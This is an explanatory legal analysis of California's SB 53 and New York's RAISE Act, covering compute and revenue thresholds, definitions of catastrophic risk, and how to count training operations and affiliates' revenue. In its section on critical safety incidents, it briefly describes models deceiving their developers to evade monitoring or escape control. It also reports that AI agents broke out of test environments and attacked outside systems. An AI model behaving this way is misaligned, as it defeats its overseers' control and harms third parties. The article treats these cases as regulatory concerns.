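# Frontier developers and large frontier developers: the compute and revenue tiers in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

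## What do SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate?

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) regulate companies that train the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Each law applies to companies that train, or start to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Both laws address extreme harms, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. California handles companion chatbots, deepfakes and privacy in separate laws.

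Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after lawmakers agreed to change it (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The changes came in a chapter amendment, a bill that makes the changes a governor and legislature agree on when an act is signed. Hochul signed the amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on 27 March 2026. It repealed the entire December version, replaced it with a new article and set 1 January 2027 as the effective date.

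Anything written about the RAISE Act before that March signature therefore describes rules that never took effect. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a useful overview of the California law, compares SB 53 with the version of the New York bill that was awaiting Hochul's decision in 2025.

### Foundation models and training operations

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a foundation model in the same words, as an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude easily meet this definition, but a program that only reads chest X-rays does not, no matter how much computing power its developer used to train it.

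Such a model consists largely of numerical parameters called weights, which help determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. A computer runs the model on a piece of data, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The work consists of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, and each calculation is called an operation. People in the field often write FLOP, for floating-point operation, which means arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. Integer operations use whole numbers, and both kinds count under the laws. The number of operations measures the total amount of computation, not its speed.

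A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the original run. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days to perform 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.

Most businesses that use AI are therefore outside both laws. A bank that runs its customer service on an OpenAI model, for example, is not a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law-firm guide to the New York act, explains that the act does not cover companies that only license or host other developers' models or build applications on them. California's definition matches New York's, so SB 53 does not cover them either.

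Lawmakers treat the amount of computing used to train a model as a stand-in for its capability. Over the past decade, developers have found that models trained with more computing, on correspondingly more data, tend to do better across a wide range of tasks. Capability is hard to write into a statute because nobody can test a model before it exists, and the tests for dangerous abilities keep changing. However, a developer can estimate the total computing before training starts.

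California's legislators did not state this reasoning in the findings that open SB 53. The closest they came was a list of factors for officials who review the law's definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial full copy of the act. Those officials must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A computing total does well on the first two factors but less well on verification, since the developer usually holds the records.

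Computing power is also an imperfect sign of danger, as the legislators recognized. They wrote in the findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation. For now, they wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

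### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

Most of the duties in both laws turn on the term catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will contribute materially to a disaster of a certain size and a certain kind. To be large enough, it must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy or damage property worth over $1 billion in total. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of these things:

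- gives expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something else unsupervised that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A catastrophic risk must involve both harm of the required size and a specified kind of conduct, but summaries often miss this. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes catastrophic risk as incidents involving "50 or more deaths", or chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion of theft or damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's overview also gives the figure as 50 or more and presents the kinds of conduct as alternatives to the death toll. The statute's casualty threshold is more than 50 people,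 and it counts serious injuries as well as deaths. A model that gives expert help with a nerve agent meets the definition only if that help creates a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the required scale.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that a model outputs if substantially the same information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. Damage to tangible or intangible property counts, but a fall in the value of shares does not. If a cyberattack reduced a company's market value by $2 billion and did $100 million of property damage, it would fall below the property threshold.

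The second item applies only when there is no human oversight, and a criminal who steers a model through each step of a bank theft is providing oversight. Unless the model also evades someone's control, that theft seems to fall outside the definition, however much money is stolen.

A critical safety incident is an event that a frontier developer must report to the state. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them away, and death or bodily injury results.
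2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour that an evaluation was built to provoke does not count.

The bar for a reportable incident is high. Stealing a leading model's weights counts as the first kind only if someone is hurt as a result. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside companies' systems, and CalMatters reported that advocates of stricter rules want a lower threshold so that the law covers more such events. The article describes reportable incidents as only those involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has come about. That omits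 the fourth kind, deception of the developer, which doesn't require a victim. An escape that injures no one and falls short of a catastrophe can still be reportable, but only if the model deceived its developer and the episode points to a materially greater danger.

SB 53's whistleblower protections use a second, slightly wider version of the list. In that version, the first kind also includes theft of weights that leads to damage to or loss of property, and the definitions cover foundation models generally. This version governs which employees are protected when they raise concerns, but it does not expand what a company must report. New York's amended act uses the narrower list word for word and has no whistleblower protections.

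### Disclosure and reporting

Both laws require developers to write documents, publish some of them and send others to the government. Neither state decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The main document is the frontier AI framework, in which a developer describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A large developer chooses the thresholds at which it will treat a model's abilities as dangerous and describes the tests and safeguards that follow. It must then comply with its framework, and the state can seek a penalty if it does not. Because the developer sets most of the standard that binds it, one that chose a lenient threshold and kept to it would be hard to fault under the framework provisions.

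SB 53 followed a more demanding California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. CalMatters describes SB 53 as "a requirement for transparency rather than regulatory control". New York's law also became less demanding. According to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two acts, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version Hochul first signed barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly outside audits. The March amendment dropped both provisions.

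New York also has a registration requirement that resembles a licence. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact people. The article sets no safety test for registration, but a developer that does not register faces a daily fine.

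Supporters of relying on disclosure argue that officials do not yet know enough to write good technical rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) warn that regulating early may lock in policies that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, with companies designing their own risk management and public bodies checking their claims. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

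Newsom has since moved towards stronger measures. On 18 November 2026 he released recommendations from an expert group, which Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises. Under the recommendations, the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards, independent testers would verify compliance, and officials could order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. SB 53 contains none of these powers. At the start of December, Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026) reported that the governor was planning an order to let agencies implement new AI rules faster.

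### The public bodies

California divides the work of carrying out SB 53 among three bodies. The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. It also runs a confidential channel through which large developers must send summaries of the risks they find in their internal use of frontier models. From 1 January 2027, it must give the Legislature and the governor an anonymised yearly report on incidents.

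Only California's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but only the Legislature can change them.

New York put its regulator inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) calls the new office the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. It will receive incident reports and risk summaries, register large developers and publish a list of them. It can also write rules to implement the act, including further reporting requirements. Cooley's lawyers highlight this power because California's agencies have nothing comparable.

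WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that the new office's first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, whom Hochul appointed in September 2026 as deputy director for the RAISE Act. The office's registration portal was open by late November. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review the safety frameworks that companies submit.

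New York's Attorney General can sue large developers for civil penalties, as in California, and announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. The office itself can impose penalties only for violations involving the disclosure statement and its fees.

### The two tiers

Both laws use the same computing threshold to determine whether a company is a frontier developer and the same revenue threshold to determine whether it is a large one. Revenue means the annual gross revenue of the company and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. Neither statute has a term for a frontier developer at or below the revenue threshold, so "smaller frontier developer" is a convenient label.

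| Tier | Computing used in training | Annual gross revenue, with affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | $500 million or less |
| Large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million |

Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a model and must report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also publish a framework and send the state regular risk summaries. News coverage tends to leave out the smaller tier. For example, The Paypers describes the RAISE Act as a law for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up with almost no revenue still has duties in both states if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.

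## When does a developer cross the computing line of 10^26 operations?

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a foundation model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, even if it never finishes or releases the model. The rule is in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code, which defines a frontier developer in subdivision (h) and a frontier model in subdivision (i). Similar questions will arise under New York's amended act from January 2027.

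The rule is fairly easy to apply to a company that trains its own models from scratch. It is harder to apply when several companies contribute to one model, or when a company uses computing power for something other than the main training run.

### Counting the operations

A model trained with exactly 10^26 operations falls just short of the threshold. The threshold is a total, but the legislators called it a "quantity of computing power", which sounds like a speed. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill for a September hearing of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, mistakenly gives the threshold in the vetoed SB 1047 as 10^26 operations per second.

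A developer can estimate its total from four numbers, using a formula in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission wrote the guidelines for the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on models above 10^25 operations. The formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the total number of operations, N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, and H is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second. U is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. *Estimation*, a methods guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, gives typical utilisation for large runs as 30% to 50%.

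A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, would reach 10^26 operations in about 33 days at 35% utilisation. That peak speed is close to the 989 trillion operations a second that the European Commission uses for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. The cluster would perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second, so it would need about 2.86 million seconds. It would take 23 days at 50% utilisation and 39 days at 30%.

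Under subdivision (i), any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" also count toward the total. Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations on the original run, which takes about 20 days on the same cluster. It then uses another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither stage would cross the line alone, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. If the chips work at the same rate throughout, the total passes 10^26 about 13 days into the reinforcement learning.

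A developer can also cross the line gradually. If it starts with a model trained on 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 3 × 10^24 operations of fine-tuning every month, it crosses in the fourth month. The legislators named fine-tuning and reinforcement learning outright and put "material" only before the other changes, which counts against any argument that the word lets a developer ignore small updates. If the developer instead makes several variants of the same base model, each variant's total should include the base training and that variant's own extra training, but not the other variants' extra training.

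SB 53 does not specify how to count operations when a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one combined step, as chips often do. Some developers report this as one operation, while Epoch AI counts it as two to match the way chip makers usually report speed. A developer near the line could halve or double its total by switching conventions. Precision, the number of digits a chip uses for each calculation, is less of a problem. The European Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision, and nothing in SB 53 suggests a discount for less precise ones.

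The Commission lets developers use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%, as long as they document their assumptions. SB 53 has no such margin and prescribes no method. California's threshold applies to the actual compute used, so a developer that estimates 9 × 10^25 operations with a 30% error could have used 1.17 × 10^26 and crossed the line.

### When the status begins

Subdivision (h) defines a frontier developer as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing on it to meet the threshold. Subdivision (i) describes a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which, read strictly, excludes a model on the first day of its training run. By including the computing a developer intends to use, the legislators covered companies whose frontier models are unfinished.

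In its first hour, the cluster in the example performs about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, roughly 0.1% of the threshold. If its owner plans to continue to 3 × 10^26 operations, the owner is already a frontier developer. Some of the act's rules can matter at that stage because, long before a release, a developer could lose control of a model or retaliate against an employee who raises concerns.

The date is less obvious for the developer that crosses the line through reinforcement learning. If it planned both stages from the start, it was a frontier developer from the first day of the original run. If it planned only the original run and decided on the reinforcement learning afterwards, the most natural date is the day of that decision, because it had already started training the model and now intended to exceed the threshold. If it never planned to exceed 10^26 operations but did, it became a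 frontier developer when the total passed that number.

The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025) that a similar rule in Europe may require a developer to notify the European Commission before it finishes training. In California, the developer does not notify anyone that it has crossed the line, so outsiders would have to find evidence of its intention in budgets, chip reservations and training plans.

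Legislative staff's descriptions of the test do not match its final wording. One California Legislature analysis, written when the bill still had developers report incidents to the Attorney General, described the bill as applying only to companies that "have trained" a model at the threshold. The final definition also covers companies that have only started training one. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or plans to train, a frontier model and has access to the necessary computing. The final definition requires the person to have at least started training, and it does not mention access. The committee's description could still help a start-up that had begun a small run and announced a huge one it could not pay for, because the start-up could argue that it hoped to do the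 huge run but did not really intend to.

The legislators did not define "initiated". The most natural starting point is when the developer begins adjusting the weights of the model it intends to finish, not when it collects data or tests its software on small models.

They also set no end date. A company that finished a frontier model in 2025 was a frontier developer when SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and it remains one even if it never trains another. By contrast, a developer's revenue tier can change every year.

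### Fine-tuning another company's model

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download the models and train them further. Suppose one company trains an open model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a travel website fine-tunes it for customer service with another 10^22. The fine-tuned model is a frontier model because subdivision (i) adds the original run to the later training. It is less clear whether the travel website is a frontier developer.

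The better reading is that the website is not a frontier developer. Subdivision (h) asks how much computing "the person has used, or intends to use", and the website used only a ten-thousandth of the threshold. If the original company's computing counted towards the website's use, that phrase would add almost nothing for a company that had finished its training, because a frontier model must already exceed 10^26 operations. The legislators' wish to spare smaller companies behind the frontier also supports this reading, as does the committee's reference to access to computing.

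One can argue the opposite, that whoever modifies a frontier model takes on its whole compute total. Subdivision (h) measures the person's use against the "technical specifications" in subdivision (i), and those specifications include the original training run. The California Legislature also directed courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. A court most concerned with dangerous models might adopt this reading.

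Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, illustrates the problem with Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the count is cumulative and Airbnb fine-tunes Qwen for customer service, it might technically be a frontier developer, although its business has nothing to do with advancing AI. The total for the Qwen model, including Airbnb's own training, would also have to exceed 10^26 operations. If the count is not cumulative, companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could build products close to the frontier on open models with little oversight. Lawfare proposes counting cumulatively for the model while limiting which companies qualify as frontier developers. The phrase "the person has used" already seems to impose much of that limit. Lawfare wants the Department of Technology to make this change, but the department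 can only recommend it.

SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, unlike SB 1047 and the EU's rules. SB 1047 would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analysis. In the EU, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

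The better reading leaves a gap. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model, but neither company has used more than 10^26 operations, so the model has no frontier developer. The cumulative reading would cover the second company, but it would also cover the travel website.

This is a practical question for Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. It built its Composer 2.5 model from the open weights of Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. It then trained the model further on a large collection of code and applied reinforcement learning, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, a second-hand account of a chart Cursor published, attributes 85% of the compute to Cursor's own training and 7.5% each to Kimi K2 and K2.5.

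If those shares are right, the choice of reading matters only if Composer 2.5's total compute is between 10^26 and about 1.18 × 10^26 operations. In that range, Cursor would be a frontier developer only on the cumulative reading. Below it, Composer 2.5 is not a frontier model. Above it, Cursor's 85% share would itself exceed the threshold, so Cursor would be a frontier developer on either reading. Most companies that fine-tune open models contribute a far smaller share than Cursor did, so the range in which the reading matters is much wider for them.

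### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, called the student, to imitate the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. The student can end up much more capable than a model of its size would normally be. If a developer trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 operations and a student with 10^25, the student does not appear to be a frontier model. The count covers the original run and later changes to a preceding model, and the student is a separate model with its own weights. The European Commission likewise leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. The first version of New York's act included a distillation test and a training-cost test, but legislators dropped both in the March 2026 amendment.

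A company that trains both models is still a frontier developer because of the teacher, but one that trains only the student, on outputs it buys from someone else's frontier model, is not. If a developer instead shrinks the teacher by deleting some of its weights and then trains what remains, it has modified a preceding model, and the teacher's original run should count towards the new model's total.

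Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. The Commission counts the computing used to generate it, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computing used to generate all 100. California's legislators did not mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^25 operations to generate private data and 8 × 10^25 to train on it. Under the Commission's method, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The phrase "computing for the original training run" in SB 53 most naturally covers only the 8 × 10^25.

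Oddly, this means that two similar training methods may be counted differently. In reinforcement learning, a model generates a great deal of text because it has to attempt each task before anything can score it. That work should count, since the legislators named reinforcement learning. A developer that has a model write solutions in advance and then trains on the good ones could plausibly report a lower total.

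### Failed experiments and abandoned runs

The threshold applies to each model, not to a company's total compute in a year. Labs run many experiments before they commit to a large training run. A researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* said the big companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training recipes. Epoch AI's study of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to separate their research and development spending, taken from their stock-market listing documents, from the cost of their final training runs. A company could therefore use several times 10^26 operations on experiments in a year without becoming a frontier developer, provided it never trained, or began to train, a model above the line. The European Commission also excludes exploratory research and failed experiments whose results the developer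 discards.

Failures within the main run are harder to classify. Suppose a training run goes wrong and the developer returns to a copy of the weights saved a week earlier. On the 100,000-chip cluster, the lost week used about 2 × 10^25 operations. These operations did not contribute to the finished model, but they were part of the original training run, so counting them is the cautious choice.

A developer that starts a run intended to reach 2 × 10^26 operations, but abandons it at 6 × 10^25, is a frontier developer while the run continues. Its status then seems to lapse, because it has not used enough computing to meet the threshold and no longer intends to. A regulator could argue that the company still qualifies because it did initiate the training of a frontier model, but the legislators wrote "intends" in the present tense, which favours the developer. Abandoning the run would not excuse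 anything the developer did while it was under way. If the developer later released the partly trained model, that model would not be a frontier model.

### Runs shared between companies

Companies sometimes train a model together. In 2026, Cursor announced a larger model with SpaceXAI that would use ten times as much total compute, according to Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop*. If two independent companies each supply 6 × 10^25 operations to train one model, the total is 1.2 × 10^26. The result is a frontier model, but neither company has crossed the 10^26 line by itself.

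The legislators combined a company's revenue with that of its affiliates, but did not do the same for computing. They also did not define "person" in the act, so it is unclear whether two partners could together count as one person. If the partners form a joint company to carry out the training run, that company is the obvious frontier developer. If one partner directs the work and the other only lends chips, the first has arguably used all the computing, as a company does when it rents chips from a cloud provider. A court would probably be unsympathetic to a corporate group that split one run between two subsidiaries to stay below the line, because courts are instructed to construe the act liberally. Two equal partners in a genuine collaboration would have a better argument that neither is covered.

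### How outsiders estimate training compute

A developer can count its operations from its own records, but outsiders usually have to estimate them because many developers do not publish a total. Epoch AI uses three main methods to make these estimates.

The most reliable way to estimate a model's training compute is to count the operations from its design. For many language models, the total is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model processes in training. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which brings the total to six. A model with 500 billion parameters would pass 10^26 operations after about 34 trillion tokens.

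The formula needs an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For example, Kimi K2.5 has roughly a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion at a time, according to Handy AI. An outsider who put the full trillion into the formula would overestimate the total by a factor of about 31.

When the design is unknown but the hardware is known, Epoch estimates compute from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, as in the 33-day example. The least direct method relies on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. For each benchmark, Epoch fits a curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the score of the model in question.

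Epoch rates its estimates as confident, likely or speculative, and gives a 90% confidence interval for each rating. The intervals are wide compared with a legal threshold, which is an exact number. The last column of the table is based on these intervals.

| Epoch's rating | 90% interval | Lowest estimate with an interval entirely above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times higher or lower | 3 × 10^26 |
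| Likely | 10 times higher or lower | 10^27 |
| Speculative | 31 times higher or lower | 3.1 × 10^27 |

The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Even that estimate would be clearly above the 10^26 line only if it had the highest confidence rating.

Epoch AI's totals also differ from California's count. Epoch records fine-tuning compute separately from main training compute, so a model that crosses the line through reinforcement learning may appear to be below it in the main column. Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Under SB 53, each version would have its own total.

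It is particularly hard to tell whether recent closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, crossed the line. Outsiders often do not know how many chips, parameters or training data were used, which rules out the two better methods. Epoch rated its estimate for GPT-4 as speculative because it depended on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch had training compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable new models it counted for 2023.

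The benchmark method works poorly when some developers train more efficiently than others. Transformer reports that xAI used more data in Grok 4's original run than any other developer had used at the time, but that evaluators did not judge the model markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. An outsider estimating compute from test scores could therefore arrive at similar totals for a very large run and a much smaller one. Epoch tries to reduce this error by comparing models of similar efficiency, but that is difficult when developers keep their methods secret.

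Epoch AI has also started to estimate the computing capacity of whole companies. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for five leading developers, including OpenAI, covering research, training and serving users. Such figures can show that a company has enough chips to train a frontier model, but not how many operations were used to train a particular model.

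## How does the $500 million revenue test work, and whose revenue counts?

Under section 22757.11(j), California's SB 53 classifies a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The law took effect at the start of 2026, so 2025 revenue was the first to count, and 2026 revenue will determine each company's tier in 2027.

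A summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) leaves out the words "in excess of", which could mislead a company with exactly $500 million in revenue into thinking it is a large frontier developer.

The California Legislature defined an affiliate as someone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, but did not define "control" or "gross revenues". The missing definitions do not matter for a company with revenue in the tens of billions, but they could decide whether a lab that has a few hundred million dollars in sales or a rich investor counts as a large frontier developer.

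### What counts as gross revenue

Gross revenue is revenue before costs, so a company can lose money and still be a large frontier developer. Money from investors does not count. A lab that raises $4 billion from venture funds, spends it all on chips and sells $60 million of subscriptions has $60 million in gross revenue, which is below the $500 million threshold. Excluding such a lab fits poorly with one of the act's stated aims, because the legislators told the Department of Technology to keep the large tier focused on "well-resourced" frontier developers.

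Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post critical of the bill, points out that the test counts all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from AI. A carmaker with $30 billion of car sales and no AI revenue would become a large frontier developer on the first day it trained a frontier model.

Sales outside California also count, because subdivision (j) sets no geographical limit. The law firm Kilpatrick (2025) notes that SB 53 covers companies based elsewhere, which may keep their accounts in other currencies. The act does not say which exchange rate to use. A Chinese lab with revenue of 3.6 billion yuan would have about $507 million at 7.1 yuan to the dollar, but about $493 million at 7.3.

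Some companies also don't use the calendar year as their financial year. A company whose financial year ends on 30 June would have to add the second half of one financial year to the first half of the next to get its calendar-year revenue.

The most important gap is the lack of an accounting standard, because labs often sell their models through cloud companies. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a lab's models on a cloud company's marketplace, and the cloud company keeps $150 million. Under US accounting rules, if the lab is the seller, it books $600 million in revenue and treats the $150 million as a cost. If the cloud company is the seller and the lab is its supplier, the lab books $450 million. Which treatment is correct depends on the contracts.

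"Gross" revenue could mean either everything customers paid or the revenue in the lab's own accounts before expenses. The second meaning is more natural, but under it, two labs with the same customers and prices can fall into different tiers.

Cloud sales made up 32% of Anthropic's revenue in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The analyst firm Futurum says in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) that Anthropic's accounting method makes its headline revenue look larger than that of rivals that report net figures.

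A similar question is whether interest counts as revenue. A lab with $200 million in sales and $8 billion in the bank at 4% would earn $320 million a year in interest, for a total of $520 million. Companies that are not lenders normally report interest separately from revenue, so the lab would probably be in the smaller tier. However, some legal tests do include interest. The US Small Business Administration, for example, counts it in a company's receipts when deciding whether the company is small enough for certain federal contracts and loans.

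### Adding the revenue of affiliates

An affiliate can be the developer's parent, subsidiary or sister company. If a holding company controls a lab, a bank and a hotel chain, the revenue of all four counts toward the lab's total. Control can also be indirect, so the revenue of the holding company's own parent counts too.

The same rule can apply without a formal corporate group. If one investor controls both a lab with $50 million in revenue and a rocket company with $10 billion, the two companies are under common control and the lab is a large frontier developer. If a private equity fund controls a lab, the revenue of every other company the fund controls would also count.

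Counting an affiliate's revenue toward the $500 million does not make the affiliate subject to SB 53. The bank and the hotel chain have no duties under the law because neither has trained a frontier model.

Earlier versions of the bill apparently counted only the developer's own revenue. The software trade group BSA described the August 2025 version as covering a person with annual gross revenue above $100 million, the threshold at the time, and did not mention affiliates. Under such a test, a rich company could keep its lab in the smaller tier by putting it in a subsidiary with few sales. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed the revenue test to protect smaller start-ups from too heavy a burden, and a rich company's subsidiary does not need that protection.

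SB 53's wording avoids a dispute that has arisen over two California climate laws, SB 253 and SB 261, which require companies above certain revenue thresholds to report on their emissions and climate risks. *Comment Letter SB 253 and 261* argues that a parent's revenue does not count toward its subsidiary's threshold because the two are separate legal entities. CSE, a consultancy, reports that most legal interpretations of SB 253 use a group's consolidated revenue. A lab could not make the letter's argument under SB 53, because subdivision (j) expressly counts affiliates' revenue.

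How to treat sales within a group is less clear. Suppose a lab takes $300 million from outside customers, and its sister company, a cloud provider, takes $250 million, including $100 million from the lab. Their revenues add up to $550 million, but consolidated accounts, which leave out sales between members of a group, would show $450 million. The word "collectively" favours the consolidated figure, because the group as a whole received only $450 million from outsiders. The Small Business Administration also excludes sales between affiliates. A court could still choose the higher figure, because the legislators asked courts to construe the act liberally.

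### Control and investment

An investor can own a valuable stake in a lab without controlling it. SB 53 sets no percentage at which ownership becomes control, but the wording of its affiliate definition closely follows Rule 405 under the US Securities Act. Under that rule, an affiliate is a person who controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another, directly or through intermediaries. Control means the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, a contract or some other means.

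California's Corporations Code defines an affiliate in much the same way and generally uses the same test of control. For certain purposes, including some mergers, control instead requires more than 50% of the voting power.

The California Consumer Privacy Act is also a useful comparison because its revenue threshold is worded almost the same as SB 53's. Both refer to annual gross revenues above a set amount in the preceding calendar year. Under the privacy act, one company controls another if it has more than half the votes in any class of voting shares, can control the election of most directors, or can exercise a controlling influence over management.

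Courts often assume that legislators who borrow a familiar legal phrase intend its familiar meaning, so the most likely test for control under SB 53 is the power to direct a company's management and policies. A court could require a voting majority instead, but then a shareholder without one would not count as an affiliate even if a contract let them choose the whole board.

The easiest case is a lab inside a rich group. Suppose a retailer with $40 billion in revenue owns 80% of the voting shares of a lab that sells $20 million a year. The retailer can choose the board, which appoints the managers, so the retailer controls the lab. Their combined revenue is $40.02 billion, which makes the lab a large frontier developer. It would still be one if it sold nothing, while an independent lab with $20 million in sales would be in the smaller tier.

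Now suppose the retailer owns only 20% of a lab with $300 million in revenue. The founders hold 55% of the votes and choose six of the seven directors, and the retailer chooses one. The retailer cannot direct the company, so its revenue does not count and the lab is in the smaller tier. The lab doesn't add 20% of the retailer's revenue either, because the test counts all of another company's revenue or none of it.

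If a contract let the retailer choose four of the lab's seven directors, the retailer would control the lab with the same 20% stake, and the lab would be a large frontier developer.

There are harder cases in between:

- A shareholder with 45% of the votes may control a company in practice if thousands of small investors hold the rest and few of them vote. The power-to-direct test can cover this shareholder, but a strict majority test would not.
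- A minority shareholder may have a veto over the budget. The Small Business Administration treats the power to block a board's decisions as a form of control. The power to stop a decision is not obviously the power to direct a company, so California could come out either way.
- Two companies may each own half of a lab. Neither can direct it alone, but each can block the other. If neither has control, a lab with two very rich parents could be in the smaller tier.

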